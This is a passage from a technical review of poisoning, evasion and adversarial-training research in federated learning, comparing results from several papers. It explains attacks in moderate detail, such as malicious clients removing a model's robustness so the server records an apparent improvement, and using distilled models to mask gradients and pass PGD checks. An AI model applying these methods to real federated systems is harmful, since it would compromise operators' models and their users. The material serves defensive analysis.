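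The server may also cheat, for instance by leaving out a client or reporting a false result. In the system that Lesaignoux and colleagues presented in September 2026, the server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it combined the updates correctly. It compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates, drops those that score below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest. The researchers chose this rule because medians and Krum would take too much computation to prove for large models. In their tests, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes. However, the server sees every update unencrypted. Armadillo hides the updates from the server but relies on it to follow the protocol.

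### What operators use, and the lack of known attacks

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that practical applications used only plain averaging to aggregate updates. They cited descriptions of Google's next-word prediction, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank, and IBM's software framework. A year later, Wen and colleagues reported that industrial systems widely used norm clipping. Practice may have changed, or the two groups may have classified the same systems differently, because a server that clips updates still averages them. Neither group suggested that operators had adopted Krum, Bulyan or the other rules with strong guarantees.

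The studies discussed here all tested attacks in simulation, and none documents an attack on a deployed federated system. The real poisoning cases at VirusTotal and Gmail involved other kinds of training. One explanation for the lack of documented attacks, based on Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument, is that criminals who control many phones have more profitable uses for them.

But the same researchers give a reason why an attack might go unnoticed. Suppose a model could reach 85% accuracy and an attacker holds it at 80%. The operator has never seen the 85% model and may take 80% for the best the task allows. A backdoor is even harder to notice. Secure aggregation also makes an attack harder to investigate, since the operator has no individual updates to examine. A crude attack that ruined a popular keyboard's predictions would be hard to miss, so the lack of known cases is reasonable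 evidence that such attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors and attacks causing small losses of accuracy are rare.

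## Participants who evade the model they helped to train

A single client may be able to evade a large federated model, even though poisoning one takes many clients. The server sends each client the current model to train, so a client can compute adversarial examples on its own copy with exact gradients, without making queries or sending false updates. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) calls this internal evasion and gives the example of a spam filter that email users train together. A spammer joins, edits a message until their own copy of the filter accepts it, and sends the message to the other users.

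Robust aggregation and norm clipping can't stop this, because the spammer's updates are honest. The cost of phones gives little protection either, because an evader needs only one phone and the skill to extract the model from it. If the finished model runs on every user's phone, an outsider could extract it too. Participating in training gives a larger advantage when a consortium keeps its model private.

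### Attacks from a client's own copy

Kim and colleagues simulated 40 clients with different mixes of CIFAR-10 images. Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For comparison, an external attacker used a separately trained surrogate. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Unaltered images | External attack | Internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
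| Federated averaging | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Each client trains alone | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Personalised models (FedEM) | 76 | 21 | 13 |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80 | 77 | 30 |
| Each client alone, with adversarial training | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Personalised models with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66 | 62 | 48 |

With adversarial training, the shared model lost only 3 points to the external attacker but 50 to an internal one. Testing only with surrogates would have missed most of this weakness.

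Clients that train alone have different models, so attacks transfer poorly between them, but their accuracy is also poor. FedEM is a compromise in which the clients train several shared models $h_1, \dots, h_M$ (three in these tests), and client $k$ combines them with its own weights:

$$h_k(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{k,m}\, h_m(x).$$

Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to this. Compared with ordinary federated adversarial training, it raised accuracy under internal attack from 30% to 48%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 66%.

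Small differences between the attacker's model and the victim's give the victim little protection. In the earlier linear classifier, if 100 of the victim's 1,000 personalised weights have the opposite sign to the attacker's, the attacker needs a budget of just over 0.0625 instead of 0.05.

In pFedDef, the server sends all the shared models to every client, so an attacker lacks only the victim's weights $\pi_{k,m}$. Kim and colleagues tried averaging the perturbations of several cooperating attackers, and pFedDef withstood this. A more demanding test would optimise a single perturbation against all three shared models at once. A simpler defence, in which clients trained the adversarially trained shared model a little further on their own data, was roughly as resistant as pFedDef. Too much of this extra training caused overfitting and lowered ordinary accuracy.

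### Attacks without seeing the model

An app's developer may encrypt the model or hide it from the phone's owner. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) therefore assume that malicious clients never see the model. These clients train honestly, then pool their data to train a surrogate, on which they craft adversarial examples to use against the federated model. The server can't identify them during training because they do nothing unusual.

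In the main experiments, 100 clients held 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. Among images that both models classify correctly and whose altered versions fool the surrogate, the transfer rate is the share whose altered versions also fool the shared model. With one client's data, a basic surrogate had a transfer rate of about 3%. Pretraining it on ImageNet and augmenting the data raised this to 36%, and the same methods gave more than 80% with seven to ten clients' data. Using AutoAttack instead of PGD gave over 80% with three clients' data, according to the results section, though the introduction appears to give 81% for five. The attack worked less well on a small convolutional network, where 20 clients' data gave a transfer rate of only 50%.

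Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred less well when the training data was spread over more clients, when clients' data differed more, and when the server averaged more clients per round. They conclude that federated training gives some protection. But these tests used centrally trained surrogates, and an attacker can use federated training for the surrogate too. Attacks fooled the federated model 72% of the time when they came from a centrally trained model and 99.8% of the time when they came from another federated model. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the surrogate and the target being trained differently, which an attacker can avoid.

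Their claim that federated models are more robust to white-box attacks also needs qualifying, because it is based on models stopped at the same clean accuracy. After both models finished adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the central model had a robust accuracy of 46.1% and the federated one 39.1%. On the larger ImageNet200 dataset, the federated model was still more robust, with 41.1% against 32.8%.

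Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study how transfer depends on the attacker's and the victim's data. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in their two datasets, and $w_A$ and $w_V$ the parameters of their local models. The theorem appears to intend a bound of the form

$$\big|\ell(x', y; w_A) - \ell(x', y; w_V)\big| \le K \sum_{c} |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|,$$

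where $K$ depends on the gradients and the training settings. (As printed, the theorem adds up the differences before taking their size, which always gives zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. The experiments use absolute differences, as here.) An attacker with the same mix of classes as the victim should therefore produce similar losses on both models. The bound doesn't show that a different mix protects the victim, and in the experiments it hardly did. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% even when clients' data differed greatly.

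Under one of the attacks, a VGG11 network trained with federated adversarial training kept 81.6% accuracy when clients had similar CIFAR-10 data and 47.5% when their data differed. Xiong and colleagues' own defence, which adds a learned filter to each client's input, raised these figures to 83.3% and 52.6%. Both figures for similar data exceed the 75.28% that the best RobustBench model achieves at the same perturbation budget, although VGG11 is a much older network. This is probably because the transferred attacks were weak. A client that attacked the exact model its victim used would probably do far more damage.

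The groups led by Kim, Li and Xiong all worked in simulation. Their results show what a client could do with a model or with data, but not how hard it is to extract a model from a real app or to deliver altered inputs to other users.

### Adversarial training on the clients

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, report the first attempt to combine adversarial training with federated learning. The clients together minimise

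$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_i + \delta, y_i; w), \qquad N = \sum_k n_k.$$

The clients perform the inner maximisation. Each one uses PGD to perturb its own images against its current local parameters, then trains on the results, often mixed with unaltered images. The server averages the updates as usual and never receives an adversarial example.

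With 51 clients that all took part in every round, this worked nearly as well as central training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 35.6% compared with 38.6%. On clothing images the gap was larger, 69.4% compared with 80.4%. A more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 people, with three clients per round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial, so Zizzo and colleagues started with a tenth and raised the share to 80% after 200 rounds. They found this schedule by trial and error, which is difficult for an operator who can't see the data. The resulting model had a robust accuracy of 33.7% and a clean accuracy of 72.3%, compared with a clean accuracy of 82.6% for ordinary federated averaging. A stronger PGD attack lowered robust accuracy by a further 10–20%.

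Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, found that robust accuracy can fall sharply late in federated training. They attribute this to the local inner maximisation, the step in which each client generates adversarial examples against its own model. If a phone holds only pictures of cats and dogs, its model becomes biased towards those two classes during training, and PGD looks for perturbations that fool this biased model. The model may become robust to perturbations that make it misclassify cats as dogs, but gain little robustness to those that make it misclassify cats as frogs. Stronger attacks during training made the clients' models drift further apart.

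Their remedy multiplies the weight of clients with low adversarial loss by $1+\alpha$ and the weight of the others by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a low-loss client gets 1.5 times the weight of a high-loss client with the same amount of data. This improved robust accuracy in their tests. Like the learned aggregation weights discussed earlier, however, it reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data. An attacker could also gain influence by reporting a low loss.

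Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image also takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is more than some phones can manage. In pFedDef, stronger devices produce extra adversarial examples to make up for weaker devices with similar data. But this makes honest updates differ more from one another, which is a problem for robust aggregation. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared sharing the adversarial examples equally among 40 clients with giving them all to 15. The uneven split reduced robustness by 14% under the trimmed mean and 20% under the median.

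*Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) cites a study by Lee, which also found that Byzantine-resilient defences substantially reduce adversarial robustness. But in Zizzo and colleagues' test on digits without attackers, the trimmed mean and Bulyan did slightly better than plain averaging, and only Krum lost robust accuracy, falling from 90.9% to 81.8%.

### Removing robustness without lowering accuracy

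*Lorica* (2025) points out that most methods for federated adversarial training assume honest clients. Zizzo and colleagues dropped this assumption and tested two aggregation rules against the "A little is enough" attack. Of the 51 clients, 24 were malicious under the trimmed mean and 12 under Bulyan, the most that each rule is designed to tolerate. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

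| Data and rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, trimmed mean | 99.0 → 94.0 | 92.8 → 46.2 |
| Digits, Bulyan | 99.1 → 96.6 | 92.7 → 79.0 |
| Clothing, trimmed mean | 85.1 → 70.0 | 69.1 → 50.5 |
| Clothing, Bulyan | 88.9 → 78.1 | 70.0 → 60.1 |

The robust accuracy figures are the highest reached during training, so they understate the damage. On digits under the trimmed mean, robust accuracy soon fell below 46%, but a server operator who checked only clean accuracy would have seen 94%. On clothing images, the operator might have noticed the 11 to 15 point loss if they knew what accuracy to expect.

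Kim and colleagues' 2023 attack is harder to notice because it targets only robustness. One client used model replacement to swap the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for an ordinary one. Robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% because the swap reversed the loss caused by adversarial training. A server that measured only clean accuracy would record the attack as an improvement.

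An attacker wouldn't normally have an ordinary model to substitute, so Kim and colleagues also show how to make one from the robust model. A few malicious clients train it for ten rounds. In the first five, half of their images are adversarially perturbed and labeled with the model's wrong predictions. In the last five, they use only unaltered images. The model soon loses its robustness but stays fairly accurate on unaltered images.

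The trimmed mean and the median both stopped the single-round attack. Against the trimmed mean, the attackers then made smaller changes over 20 rounds and reduced robust accuracy to between 1% and 12%. But each of these tests had more attackers than the number of values the rule trimmed from each end, for example five attackers when it trimmed two or four. The result therefore shows the danger of underestimating the number of attackers more than a weakness in a correctly set rule. The median largely withstood the attack until more than half the clients were malicious. Kim and colleagues prefer the trimmed mean on privacy grounds, but both rules sort the individual values, which secure aggregation hides. Their main tests also leave out norm clipping, and five of 40 clients is a far larger share than an attacker is likely to control on a large phone service.

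### What a server would have to check

A server with suitable data of its own could test each new model by attacking it with PGD. This works even with secure aggregation, because the server tests the combined model and doesn't need the individual updates. The test would expose the attacks above, but not one that masks the model's gradients.

Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated such an attack against Krum in 2020. The malicious clients used defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, here 100. When the server uses the network without this division, the logits are about 100 times larger. In a two-class problem, if the true class's logit leads by 2, the other class has a probability of 12%. If it leads by 200, that probability is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient then vanishes, so PGD fails. On digits, the model's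 robust accuracy appeared to be 82.0%, but an attacker who divided the logits by a suitable constant before computing the gradient reduced it to 0.3%.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, looked for a check that would detect this. They simulated 500 clients, 35% of them malicious, and sampled five in each round. The server used the median, which fails when at least three of the five are malicious, as happens in about 23% of rounds. Once training had nearly converged, the attackers waited for such a round and substituted a distilled model or one with a backdoor. On digits, the two substituted models scored 95.2% and 94.1% under PGD, while the honestly trained model scored 92.0%. All three had clean accuracy above 97%.

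Formal verification separated the honest model from the false ones. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the server could certify 91.4% of the test digits on the honest model and none on either false model. On CIFAR-10, it could certify 60% of images on the honest model at a budget of 1/255, 41% on the backdoored one and none on the distilled one. At the full budget of 8/255, it could certify no images on any model, but its bounds on the loss were still much worse for the false models. Verification is slow, so the server checked only 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who knows which images the server will check could train a false model to pass on those. Zizzo and colleagues tried this and couldn't produce a working CIFAR-10 model, but another attacker might succeed.

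Comparing white-box and black-box results, as described earlier, takes less work and might have caught the attack on Krum. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced the distilled model's accuracy to 12.6%, although it had appeared to be 82.0% under PGD.

### How this differs from a backdoor

One of the false models in the 2021 study had a backdoor triggered by faint vertical stripes. The stripes changed each pixel by less than the adversarial budget and left the image's true class the same, so an image with them also meets the definition of an adversarial example. It differs from an ordinary adversarial example because the attacker chose the stripes and trained the model to respond to them, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't use it.

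Kim and colleagues' attack plants no trigger, although the title of their paper calls it a backdoor attack. A defender who searches the model for a trigger will therefore find nothing. The attack removes a protection, after which anyone with the model or a good surrogate can compute a new perturbation for each input and choose at that moment which wrong class the model predicts, even if they have no connection with the malicious clients. In internal evasion, the attacker doesn't interfere with training and exploits weaknesses that honest training left.

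*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, an October 2026 preprint, describes an attack between these cases. Compromised vehicles change selected features of malicious training samples but keep the correct labels, which moves the decision boundary. As the number of compromised vehicles grows, the model classifies more malicious samples as harmless, while clean accuracy hardly changes. But the test samples carry the same feature changes as the training samples, which work much like a trigger. The experiment doesn't show that the model becomes easier to evade in other ways.
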